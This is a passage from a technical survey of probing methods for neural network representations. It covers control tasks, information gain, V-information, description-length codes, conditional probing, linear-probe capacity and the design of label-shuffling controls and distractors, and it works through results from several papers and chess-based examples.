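Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy is an upper bound on it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer. It exceeds H(T | R) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones.

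A better probe therefore gives a tighter estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best one available, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding the information in the representation, so they think Hewitt and Liang were wrong to ask which had happened.

As a baseline, they propose a control function c, which alters the representation and leaves the labels alone. The gain is the information lost in the alteration:

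G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

To estimate the gain, they train one probe on R and another on c(R), then subtract the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. Their control functions replace each of BERT's contextual vectors with a vector for the word alone, so the gain measures what context adds. One function uses fastText vectors, which are learned from large amounts of text, and the other uses one-hot vectors, which identify each word without showing which words are similar.

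Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one that did best on validation data. These are some of their results for parts of speech, in bits:

| Language | H(T) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Left after one-hot | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
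| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

The estimated gain over fastText was negative in six of the eleven languages. A true gain can't be negative, because processing never adds information, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. On dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, the gain over fastText was positive in every language but at most about 12% of H(T). They conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

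That conclusion depends heavily on the baseline. The gain over one-hot vectors reached 34% of H(T) for dependency labels in Tamil. A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so in theory a fastText vector can't contain more information about the tag. Yet probes did better with fastText on both tasks in all eleven languages, presumably because similar words have similar vectors and the probe can generalise from one to another. The gap between the two gains must therefore come from how easily a probe can learn from the vectors, which isn't supposed to affect mutual information.

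### Total information or ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues proved that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that the sentence adds to the word alone, which is the same for every network that keeps the whole sentence. They accepted that BERT may still make the information easier to extract. They did not try to measure ease of extraction, but they urged others to define it rigorously.

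Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw a different conclusion from the same proof, namely that probing shouldn't estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the unencrypted version, because mutual information includes anything that could be recovered with unlimited computation, even by breaking the encryption. Similarly, a function that assigns a different whole number to every sentence preserves all the information that BERT does, but its output is useless to almost any reader.

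They use a measure called V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It limits the reader to a chosen family V of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains is

H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log f[R](Y)], taken over all probes f in V,

which is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family can achieve. V-information is the amount by which R lowers this uncertainty. Processing can increase it, so a network can create V-information by putting a property into a form that the family can read.

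This answers the objection well. If a linear probe yields 2 bits of V-information and a stronger probe yields 3, the results don't conflict, because each measures how much information its own family of probes can extract. But researchers have to justify their choice of family. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

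### Control accuracy depends on the network

Control tasks are supposed to isolate the probe's contribution, because the network can't have learned random labels. If only the probe contributed, replacing the trained network with one that has random weights wouldn't change control accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters.

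The experiment compared a linear probe, an MLP and a method based on prompting. The prompting method trains 200 vectors that go in front of the text, leaves the network's own weights frozen, and takes the network's next-token prediction as the answer. The accuracies on part-of-speech tags were, in percent:

| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Random: real tags | Random: control tags |
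|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

With a random network in place of the trained one, control accuracy fell by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. Neither network had been trained on the random tags, so the trained one must have helped in some other way. It probably makes words easier to tell apart, at least for probes trained with a single pass over the data, as these were. Prompting also depends on the network's own layers, which may be why it failed almost completely when those layers were random.

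The two baselines, control tasks and a random network, rank the methods in opposite orders. Prompting is the least selective on the trained network, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network, its accuracy on the real tags is barely above the majority rate of 12.58%, which suggests that prompting learns the least by itself. *Probing via Prompting* relies on the random-network result and recommends prompting.

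The selectivity figures have two other problems. The linear probe used activations from only the last layer, while the MLP used a learned mixture of layers. If words are harder to recognise in the last layer, as they are in other networks, this difference alone would make the linear probe look more selective. The majority rates also differ, at 12.58% for the real tags and 6.58% for the control tags. This 6-point difference is enough to explain prompting's selectivity of 5.5 on the random network.

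Researchers can still use selectivity to compare how much worse two probes do on arbitrary word labels than on real ones, if both probes read the same activations and are trained in the same way. But selectivity can't separate the probe's contribution from the network's. Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 points even on the untrained contextualiser.

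*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) ran control tasks on BERT and two versions of Sheared-Llama. In all five tasks, MLP probes did much worse on the control labels than on the real ones, and the paper concludes that the probes were highly selective. The gap is useful evidence that the probes weren't simply memorising, but its size isn't a sound basis for comparing the models.

The same caution applies when comparing one network at different stages of training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* follows the language models Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B through 19 checkpoints, and identifies when a concept becomes readable by finding the steepest rise in selectivity. As with layers, a rise may only mean that word identity has become harder to read. The paper sensibly compares the results with those from raw probe scores.

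### Whether the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to settle the dispute by showing that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent. They start from an identity for the probe's cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the task well (a small KL term). Zhu and Rudzicz argue that Hewitt and Liang were therefore right to distinguish between the two.

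They then measure selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Subtracting the real task's cross-entropy from the control task's gives I(T; R), apart from constants and the difference between two KL terms. The error in the estimate of gain has almost the same form, so the two criteria should choose similar probes.

The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Before anyone draws the labels, this is true. But each experiment draws them once, and from then on a word's label depends only on the word. If the representation identifies the word, it determines the label completely, which is how probes reach control accuracies above 90%. The control task's cross-entropy is then just its KL term, and the difference becomes

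KL(control) − KL(real) − H(T | R).

When the representation leaves little uncertainty about the real tags, this mostly compares how well the probe fits the two sets of labels, so it is closer to a measure of ease than to an estimate of information. The proof of near-equivalence also assumes that the control function removes everything relevant to the tag, but Pimentel and colleagues deliberately used control functions that keep the word's identity.

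The experiments support the claim even less. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes of multilingual BERT in more than 10,000 configurations and ranked them by each criterion. They report that the rankings "highly agree", but the Spearman correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They argue in defence that two rankings by the same criterion agree no better when one uses accuracy and the other uses cross-entropy. Those correlations were between 0.06 and 0.18, which shows only that those rankings also disagree.

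The two criteria lead to similar rules of thumb. On both, probes scored better with a little weight decay, and MLPs with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units scored better than simpler probes and many larger ones. But Belinkov overstates the case when he writes in his review that the criteria are almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

An accurate probe can still have poor cross-entropy, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In *Cosine Misleads*, the probes for all five versions of the model were highly selective, but for three versions the probe's cross-entropy was worse than that of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each answer letter. The estimated lower bound on mutual information for those three was therefore zero. A probe that picks the right letter 55% of the time will do worse than such a predictor if it gives the right letter a probability of only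 1% whenever it is wrong. A less confident probe might well have found some information, so a bound of zero doesn't mean that there is none.

### Description length

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who wrote *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. The simpler of the two methods is called the online code:

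1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe design, a random seed and a training procedure, and divide the data into blocks. Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first ends after 0.1% of the data, and each later one ends at about twice the share of the one before, up to 100%.
2. Alice sends the first block without a probe. With K possible labels, each label costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both of them train the probe on all the labels sent so far. They get identical probes, so Alice never has to send the weights.
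4. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over every block but the last. No one actually sends a message. The researcher trains the probe on larger and larger subsets and adds up the costs.

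Suppose 1,000 chess positions, each labelled with one of six piece types, are split into blocks of 100, 300 and 600. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 × log₂ 6, or about 259 bits. If a probe trained on that block, using one layer of a model, assigns 50% probability to each correct label in the second block, those labels take 300 bits. If a probe trained on the first two blocks assigns 80% in the last block, those labels take about 193 bits, for a total of 752. If probes on another layer also reach 80% in the last block but only 25% in the second, the total is 1,052 bits. Probes on the two layers end up equally accurate, but those on the first layer need fewer examples.

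Random labels lengthen the code because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has seen the word. It can often guess the real tag of a new word from similar words or from the sentence, but a random tag costs the full price. If a text has 40,000 word types and each random tag costs 4 bits, these first encounters alone cost at least 160 kilobits. Voita and Titov's results for ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, were:

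| Layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control tags | Online code: real tags | Online code: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but their code is 1.7 times as long (Voita and Titov say at least twice as long). The accuracies correctly reflect how well layer 0 identifies words, though Voita and Titov present this as a case where description length is correct and accuracy is wrong. When a vocabulary is large, random tags take many bits to send regardless of what the network has learned, so a longer control code is weak evidence about the network.

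Comparing code lengths for the real tags is more informative than comparing accuracies. Accuracy ranked layers 1 and 2 differently depending on the random seed (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% against 97.48% with another), but their code lengths remained clearly different. At layer 0, the real tags had a shorter code than the control tags in all ten probe designs, even though accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight of them.

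Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, treats each of the probe's weights as uncertain and adds the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to describe the labels. Training therefore removes units that add more bits than they save. For layer 1, the MLP's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 on the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 on the control tags. The method automates Hewitt and Liang's manual search for a small probe that was still accurate.

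The variational and online codes usually agree, including when Voita and Titov compare ELMo with a version that has random weights above the word vectors. On parts of speech, the first layer's accuracy was 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. The codes disagreed at layer 2 on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The random network's variational code was slightly shorter than the trained one's (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but its online code was longer (65 against 55).

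Code length grows with the amount of data, so researchers often report compression, which is the length of a uniform code (log₂ K bits per label) divided by the length of the probe's code. Compression has the same weakness as comparing accuracy with uniform chance. If 40% of best moves are pawn moves, 20% are knight moves and each of the other four types has 10%, a code based on these frequencies alone needs 2.32 bits per label instead of 2.58. It achieves a compression of 1.11 without any activations. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which applies the online code to gender information in language models, uses the inverse ratio, the length of the probe's code divided by that of the uniform code, so lower numbers are better.

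### Conditional probing

Researchers often measure what a layer has added by probing it, probing a baseline such as the word vectors, and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can fail. If a layer encodes the part of speech only for words used in an unusual way, a probe of that layer does worse than a probe of the word vectors, because most words are used in the usual way. The difference is then negative, even though the layer contains information that the word vectors lack.

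Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes:

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Conditional probing compares two probes, one given the baseline (B) concatenated with the representation (R) and the other given the baseline concatenated with zeros. If word vectors alone give 90% accuracy, the layer alone gives 60% and both together give 98%, ordinary subtraction gives −30 points and conditional probing gives +8. When performance is measured by negative cross-entropy, the difference between the two probes estimates conditional V-information, H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R). Pimentel and colleagues train separate probes on R and c(R), so their gain is in practice ordinary subtraction, although it looks like a conditional measure.

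Conditional probing helps explain why part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, a question Hewitt and Liang left open. With linear probes and 17 coarse tags, ordinary subtraction of the word-vector baseline gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the difference therefore came from information already in the word vectors that layer 2 had partly lost. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, ordinary subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors fades. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers.

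The result still depends on the family of probes. A linear probe adds the contributions of B and R separately. If R indicated only whether a word has its less common tag, the probe would have to combine that with the word's identity to identify the tag, which a linear probe generally can't do. Conditional probing could then miss information that an MLP probe would detect.

Recent studies of language models use both kinds of comparison. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) uses the ordinary kind to study which words a speaker would stress. It trains the same probe on a contextual layer of Qwen3.8 27B and on the embedding layer, which processes each word without context. On the embedding layer, the probe scored 62.9% on a three-way task, close to the 62.0% from giving each word its most common label. The paper concludes that the contextual layer contains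 what the probe finds beyond word identity. The best commercial model scored only 60.5% when asked directly, so a model can't always report the information that a probe can extract.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a ceiling to the comparison. Its floor is how well a chosen set of simple information predicts the property, and its ceiling is how well the full input predicts it. A probe score of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65, but not if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 0.95.

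### When two probes tie on accuracy

Suppose a linear probe and an MLP are trained on the same layer of a chess network, and both predict the piece type of the best move with 80% accuracy. The probe with higher selectivity is worse at learning arbitrary labels for recurring items. If no position recurs, the control task can't distinguish the two probes.

Gain doesn't measure memorisation. With a fixed baseline, the baseline's cross-entropy is the same for both probes, so the probe with the lower cross-entropy on the real task has the higher gain. If the probes are equally accurate, the one with the higher gain gives better probabilities, for instance by assigning less probability to its wrong answers. This makes it the better estimator of the information in the layer, even if the probe itself learned most of the task.

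Description length favours the probe that learned the piece types from fewer positions or with weights that take fewer bits to encode. It can also distinguish two layers on which the same probe performs equally well, as in the example with codes of 752 and 1,052 bits.

Conditional probing is more useful for that second kind of tie, between layers. With the board as the baseline, a layer that only copies the board adds nothing, but one that computes which piece should move can add a lot for a linear probe, because the probe could hardly find the best move from the board alone.

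## Choosing which labels to randomise

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives each word type one random label. Other tests that are also said to use "random labels" assign them to places in a text, whole sequences or single examples. The unit that receives the label determines what the training and test data have in common, and therefore what a probe's score on the random labels means.

*Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* applied the word-type version to an MLP probe of RoBERTa, with 17 parts of speech. The probe scored 96% on the real tags and 63% on the random ones. If each occurrence of a word had been given a fresh random tag, with all 17 equally likely, the same probe on the same activations would have scored about 6%. It could still have memorised the training tags just as well, but they would not have helped it predict the test tags.

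### Shuffling the labels of single examples

The simplest method is to permute the real labels among the examples, so that each example keeps its activations but gets another example's label. The training labels then can't be used to predict the label of any held-out example. Held-out accuracy stays around the base rate whether the probe is linear or a very large MLP, so a low score doesn't show that a probe is too weak to memorise.

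The base rate needs some care when the labels are unbalanced, because two probes that have learned nothing that generalises can score differently on shuffled labels. With the earlier mix of best moves (40% pawn moves, 20% knight moves and 10% for each of the other four piece types), a probe that always answers "pawn" scores 40%. A probe that overfits, and gives each answer as often as it occurred in training, scores 0.4² + 0.2² + 4 × 0.1² = 24%.

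Shuffling examples helps detect leakage, where information about the test labels reaches the probe. For example, a researcher might pick the 50 neurons that correlate best with the labels across the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Out of thousands of neurons, some will correlate with any set of labels by chance, in the test examples as well as the training ones. If she shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, the probe will still beat the base rate, which exposes the mistake. She won't notice it if she shuffles only after picking the neurons.

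Shuffling the labels does not detect duplicates across the training and test sets. If a chess position appears in both, its two copies get unrelated labels after the shuffle, so the duplicate inflates the real score but not the shuffled one. Giving each distinct position one random label, as in a control task, would reveal the problem because both copies would share that label.

Repeated shuffles also provide a null distribution, the range of scores that a probe gets by luck, which is the basis for permutation p-values.

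### How many random labels a linear probe can fit

Training accuracy on shuffled labels does depend on the probe's capacity. For linear probes with two possible labels, there is an exact theory of how many labellings a probe can fit perfectly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered N points in d dimensions and hyperplanes through the origin, which correspond to a linear probe without an offset. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label the points, the number that a hyperplane can separate is

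C(N, d) = 2 × [sum of binom(N − 1, k) for k = 0 to d − 1],

where binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first N points that some hyperplane separates. If one of the hyperplanes that separate them passes through the new point, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(N, d − 1) of the old labellings count twice. Therefore

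C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1),

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

When N is at most d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᴺ⁻¹, so a linear probe can fit any labelling. When N = 2d, the sum includes half of the coefficients, and by symmetry these add up to half of the total, so the probe can fit half of all labellings. Cover called 2d, which is two points for each adjustable weight, the separating capacity.

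An offset acts as one extra dimension, so d + 1 replaces d in the formula. For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 chess positions and a layer with 4,096 activations. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible yes/no labellings of the positions, or about 10³⁰¹, and a linear probe can fit every one of them if the activations are in general position. It can also fit any assignment of six piece types, because a linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any scores. If she trains the probe without a regularisation penalty on 800 positions and tests it on the other 200, training accuracy can reach 100% on both the real and the shuffled labels, while held-out accuracy on the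 shuffled labels is about the base rate. Someone who saw only the held-out accuracy could easily conclude that the probe cannot memorise.

Even training accuracy says little here, since any unpenalised linear probe could reach 100%. It becomes informative near the capacity of 8,192 examples. An approximation in Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, puts the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit at about

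Φ((2d − N) / √N),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 4,096 dimensions, the share is about 98% for 8,000 examples, 50% for 8,192 and 1% for 8,400. Cover's formula counts only perfect fits, however, and a probe that can't fit every label may still fit most of them. It's therefore better to report the training accuracy itself than to report whether it reached 100%.

Cover also examined what such a probe predicts for a new point. He called a point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training data put it in one class and some in the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With three times as many training points as dimensions (12,288 in this example) and random labels, about half of new points are still ambiguous by his formula.

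The first of these results applies to real labels too. With 1,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, the training data alone don't determine the label of any new position. If the probe still does well on held-out positions, examples with the same label must lie close together in some useful sense, and the training method must have found a suitable hyperplane among the many that fit. Cover deliberately left both effects out of his analysis.

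Real activations may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) points out that if the points lie in a subspace, the count applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of d. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) proves bounds for arbitrary sets of points. If the activations have rank r, a probe without an offset can fit at most C(N, r) labellings. If the 1,000 activation vectors span only 300 dimensions, the capacity is at most 600, and the probe can fit practically none of the possible labellings of all 1,000. For data made up of several low-dimensional pieces, Häberle and Bölcskei find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans.

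The rank of the activations is therefore worth computing before applying Cover's count. Identical vectors also limit how well a probe can fit shuffled labels. At a language model's embedding layer, every occurrence of "the" may have the same vector, and if the shuffle gives these occurrences different labels, no probe of any size can fit all the labels.

### Exchanging the labels of whole sequences

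Many datasets contain long sequences with a label at every position, and neighbouring labels are often related. Shuffling the labels individually destroys this relation and can make chance results look more stable than they are. If a test set has 50 sequences of 40 positions each, and neither the labels nor the probe's answers change within a sequence, the 2,000 positions amount to only 50 independent results. With two equally common labels, a chance score will then typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for 2,000 independent results.

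In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) avoided this by moving each sequence's labels as a block. Jiang trained small four-layer networks, including Transformers and recurrent networks, on three tasks in which the correct answer changes as the network reads. In Parity, the answer is whether a string of zeros and ones has had an odd number of ones so far. In Dyck, it is the number of brackets currently open, from 0 to 10. In S₃, it is the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects, which has six possible values.

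The string 1011 has the Parity labels odd, odd, even, odd, and the string 0110 has even, odd, even, even. The control might pair the activations from 1011 with the labels of 0110. Each position keeps its label frequencies, and successive labels still follow on from one another, but they have nothing to do with the string that the network read. Jiang used ten such permutations across three training runs of the networks. These are the accuracies, in percent:

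| Task | Baseline from position alone | Range of control means | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50.00 | 49.80 to 50.20 | 99.97 to 100 |
| Dyck | 24.23 | 24.15 to 24.32 | 100 |
| S₃ | 17.71 | 17.47 to 17.88 | at least 93.83 |

The Dyck baseline is far above uniform chance, which is 9.1% for eleven depths. The first bracket always opens, and each bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones. Shuffling individual labels across all positions would have destroyed this pattern and hidden how well position alone predicts depth.

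The results rule out position as the explanation for the high scores. They also make leakage of test labels unlikely, because the same procedure finds nothing beyond position when the labels come from other sequences.

The control scores don't show that the probe has little capacity to memorise, although Jiang presents the control as a selectivity test like Hewitt and Liang's. Each sequence was entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, and the labels swapped between sequences follow no rule that links the two sets, so a probe with unlimited capacity would also have scored about 50% on the Parity control.

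They also don't show that the network computed the answer in the form the probe predicts. Jiang notes that bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can easily obtain it from any representation that encodes bracket counts. For Parity, comparing layers is more informative. In Mamba, a type of recurrent network, probe accuracy rose from about 55% after the first layer to nearly 100% after the fourth. The probe's design and labels were the same at both layers, so the later layers must have made parity much easier to read.

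Jiang controlled for counting by matching the test examples instead of randomising labels. A further experiment probed for which of two types the innermost open bracket was. A predictor that used only the counts of earlier symbols reached 75.5%, so Jiang built a test set in which neither these counts nor the last four symbols gave any information about the answer. On this set, probes of the Transformer's third layer scored 96.1% if the network had learned to predict the bracket type but 54.3% if it had learned to predict depth, a difference that counting can't explain.

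### Two controls for position in a chain of reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict which reasoning states give the right answer when patched. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so the paper tests how far position explains the probes' success. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a randomly chosen failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

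A probe can score above chance using position alone. Suppose 40 of 100 early states succeed, and 10 of 100 late states do. A probe that uses only whether a state is early or late ranks every early state above every late one. Among all pairs of a successful and a failed state, it ranks the successful state higher in 48% and ties in 44%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.70.

The study uses two controls, which treat this shortcut differently. The origin control gives every state at the same position one fixed random label, in both training and test questions. In the small example, all early states might get "failed" and all late states "successful", and a probe that recognised position perfectly would score 1.0. This is the word-type control with positions in place of words. It tests whether a probe can identify positions and memorise an arbitrary label for each.

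The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. In the example, 40 of the early states and 10 of the late ones would still be labelled "successful", but they would be chosen at random. Position alone would still give an AUROC of 0.70, and nothing else about a state would help predict its label. This control measures how much the actual success rates at different positions contribute to the score.

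The study ran both controls on 25 tasks and two language models, for a total of 50 probes at the main layers. The mean AUROCs were:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes. Origin selectivity was negative for one of them, Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes. That probe scored 0.524 on the real labels, barely better than guessing.

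The within-position result is the more relevant of the two. A probe can benefit from a gradual decline in success by roughly estimating how far the reasoning has gone, without memorising an arbitrary label for each of several hundred positions. The within-position control preserves this decline, and its low scores suggest that position explains only a small part of the probes' performance.

The within-position control also breaks the link between a question and its labels, which leaves room for another shortcut. If most states from easy questions succeed, a probe could separate states at the same position by recognising easy questions, and some of the selectivity may come from this. To test this, a researcher could shuffle labels among nearby positions of the same question, which would preserve each question's success rate and, roughly, the decline over time.

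The strength of the penalty on the probe's weights may also matter, because the controls used the value chosen for the real labels. A different value might have raised the control scores and lowered the selectivities, though probably not by enough to close gaps of this size.

When the study tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, it used only the within-position control. The origin control's random label for position 12 in one task is unrelated to its label for position 12 in another, so a probe trained on those labels has nothing to transfer. A decline in success over time might transfer, but control probes trained on it scored 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen on the other tasks, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

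### Choosing what to keep

A good rule is to name the shortcut the probe might be using, keep it available and randomise everything else. The shortcut must be specific because it determines what the random labels should depend on. "The probe might be memorising" is too vague, but "the probe might be recognising the word" or "the probe might be using how long the game has lasted" is specific enough.

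| Suspected explanation | Random labels | What the held-out score measures |
|---|---|---|
| The probe recognises words | One label per word type | How well it can memorise labels for words |
| The probe recognises positions | One label per position | How well it can memorise labels for positions |
| Some labels are more common at some positions | Real labels shuffled within each position | How much the real link between position and label helps |
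| Labels depend on position and on their neighbours | Whole label sequences exchanged | How much position helps, with realistic variation between runs |
| Test labels have leaked | Labels shuffled among all examples, before every other step | The base rate, unless there is a leak |

Assigning a fixed random label to each value of the shortcut shows how much a probe could learn from the shortcut. This method requires the same values to occur in the training and test data. Shuffling the real labels among examples with the same shortcut value shows how much the shortcut helps on the actual task.

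Suppose a chess researcher trains a probe to predict which type of piece makes the best move, but suspects that it only detects the phase of the game. Half of her positions are openings, where 50% of best moves are pawn moves and 10% are king moves. The other half are endgames, where 20% are pawn moves and 50% are king moves. If she shuffles labels among all positions, a probe can score at most about 35%, by always answering "pawn". If she shuffles within each phase, a probe that recognises the phase can score 50% by answering "pawn" in openings and "king" in endgames. An accuracy of 56% on the real labels is 21 points above the first control but only 6 points above the second.

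She could keep more than the phase, for instance by shuffling only among positions with the same pieces left on the board. But the smaller and more uniform the groups are, the less the shuffle changes. If 90% of the positions in a group have one label and the rest share another, about 82% will keep the same label after the shuffle. If each group contains only copies of a single board, the control is identical to the real task, and selectivity is zero however good the network is.

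She also has to decide whether the remaining pieces count as a shortcut. The best move can't be a queen move if the player has no queen, so a network that chooses good moves has to represent which pieces are left. Keeping this information in the control makes sense if she wants to know whether the network has picked out one of the available pieces, but not if she wants to know whether it tracks which pieces are available.

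## Choosing the wrong answers a probe must reject

When a probe must pick the true answer from a list, the distractors determine which shortcuts work. The researcher therefore has to decide which shortcuts to leave available, much as she does when randomising labels.

In this kind of test, the probe takes the representation h and a description of one option, and returns a score. The probe's answer is the option with the highest score. For example, a vector m might describe a chess move by its starting square and destination. A bilinear probe like the one for dependency edges then scores the move as mᵀWh plus an offset, where W is a matrix of learned weights. Training applies a softmax to the scores of all the options and raises the probability of the true one.

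### Four sets of wrong moves

No published experiment seems to compare legal-move distractors with piece-type distractors on the same chess probe, but a constructed example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that White's best move takes a knight from g3 to f5. White has 30 legal moves, about a quarter of them by knights, and the queen is the only other piece that can reach f5. The researcher draws three distractors independently from one of these sets:

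| Set | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of squares | Any starting square and any different destination | b7 to h2, e6 to a1, h8 to c3 |
| Piece-type swaps | The true destination with another piece type | bishop to f5, rook to f5, queen to f5 |
| Random legal moves | Any other legal move | pawn a2 to a3, queen d3 to d2, knight g3 to h5 |
| Same-piece legal moves | Any other legal knight move | knight g3 to h5, knight g3 to e2, knight c3 to d5 |

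Suppose three probes each extract a single fact from the activations. The piece-type probe detects that a knight should move, but not which knight or where. The legality probe detects which moves are legal, but not which of them is good. The destination probe detects that some piece should move to f5. Each probe picks an option that fits its fact, choosing at random if there are several.

Let n be the number of distractors and q the probability that a distractor fits the fact as well as the true move does. If k distractors fit, the probe guesses among k + 1 options and is right with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over k gives

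accuracy = Σ binom(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / (k + 1), summed from k = 0 to n.

Since binom(n, k)/(k + 1) equals binom(n + 1, k + 1)/(n + 1), the sum simplifies to

accuracy = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)q).

For the piece-type probe and random legal moves, q is about 0.25. With three distractors, the chances that zero, one, two or three of them are knight moves are 27/64, 27/64, 9/64 and 1/64. The probe is right with probability 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 in these cases, so its average accuracy is 68.4%, which matches the formula.

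The other values of q are just as easy to find. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of squares, of which 30 are legal moves. One of the five swaps, the queen's, is legal, so q is 0.2 for the legality probe on swaps. These are the resulting accuracies, in percent, where guessing gives 25:

| Distractors | Piece-type probe | Legality probe | Destination probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of squares | 95.4 | 98.9 | 97.7 |
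| Piece-type swaps | 100 | 73.8 | 25 |
| Random legal moves | 68.4 | 25 | 94.9 |
| Same-piece legal moves | 25 | 25 | 100 |

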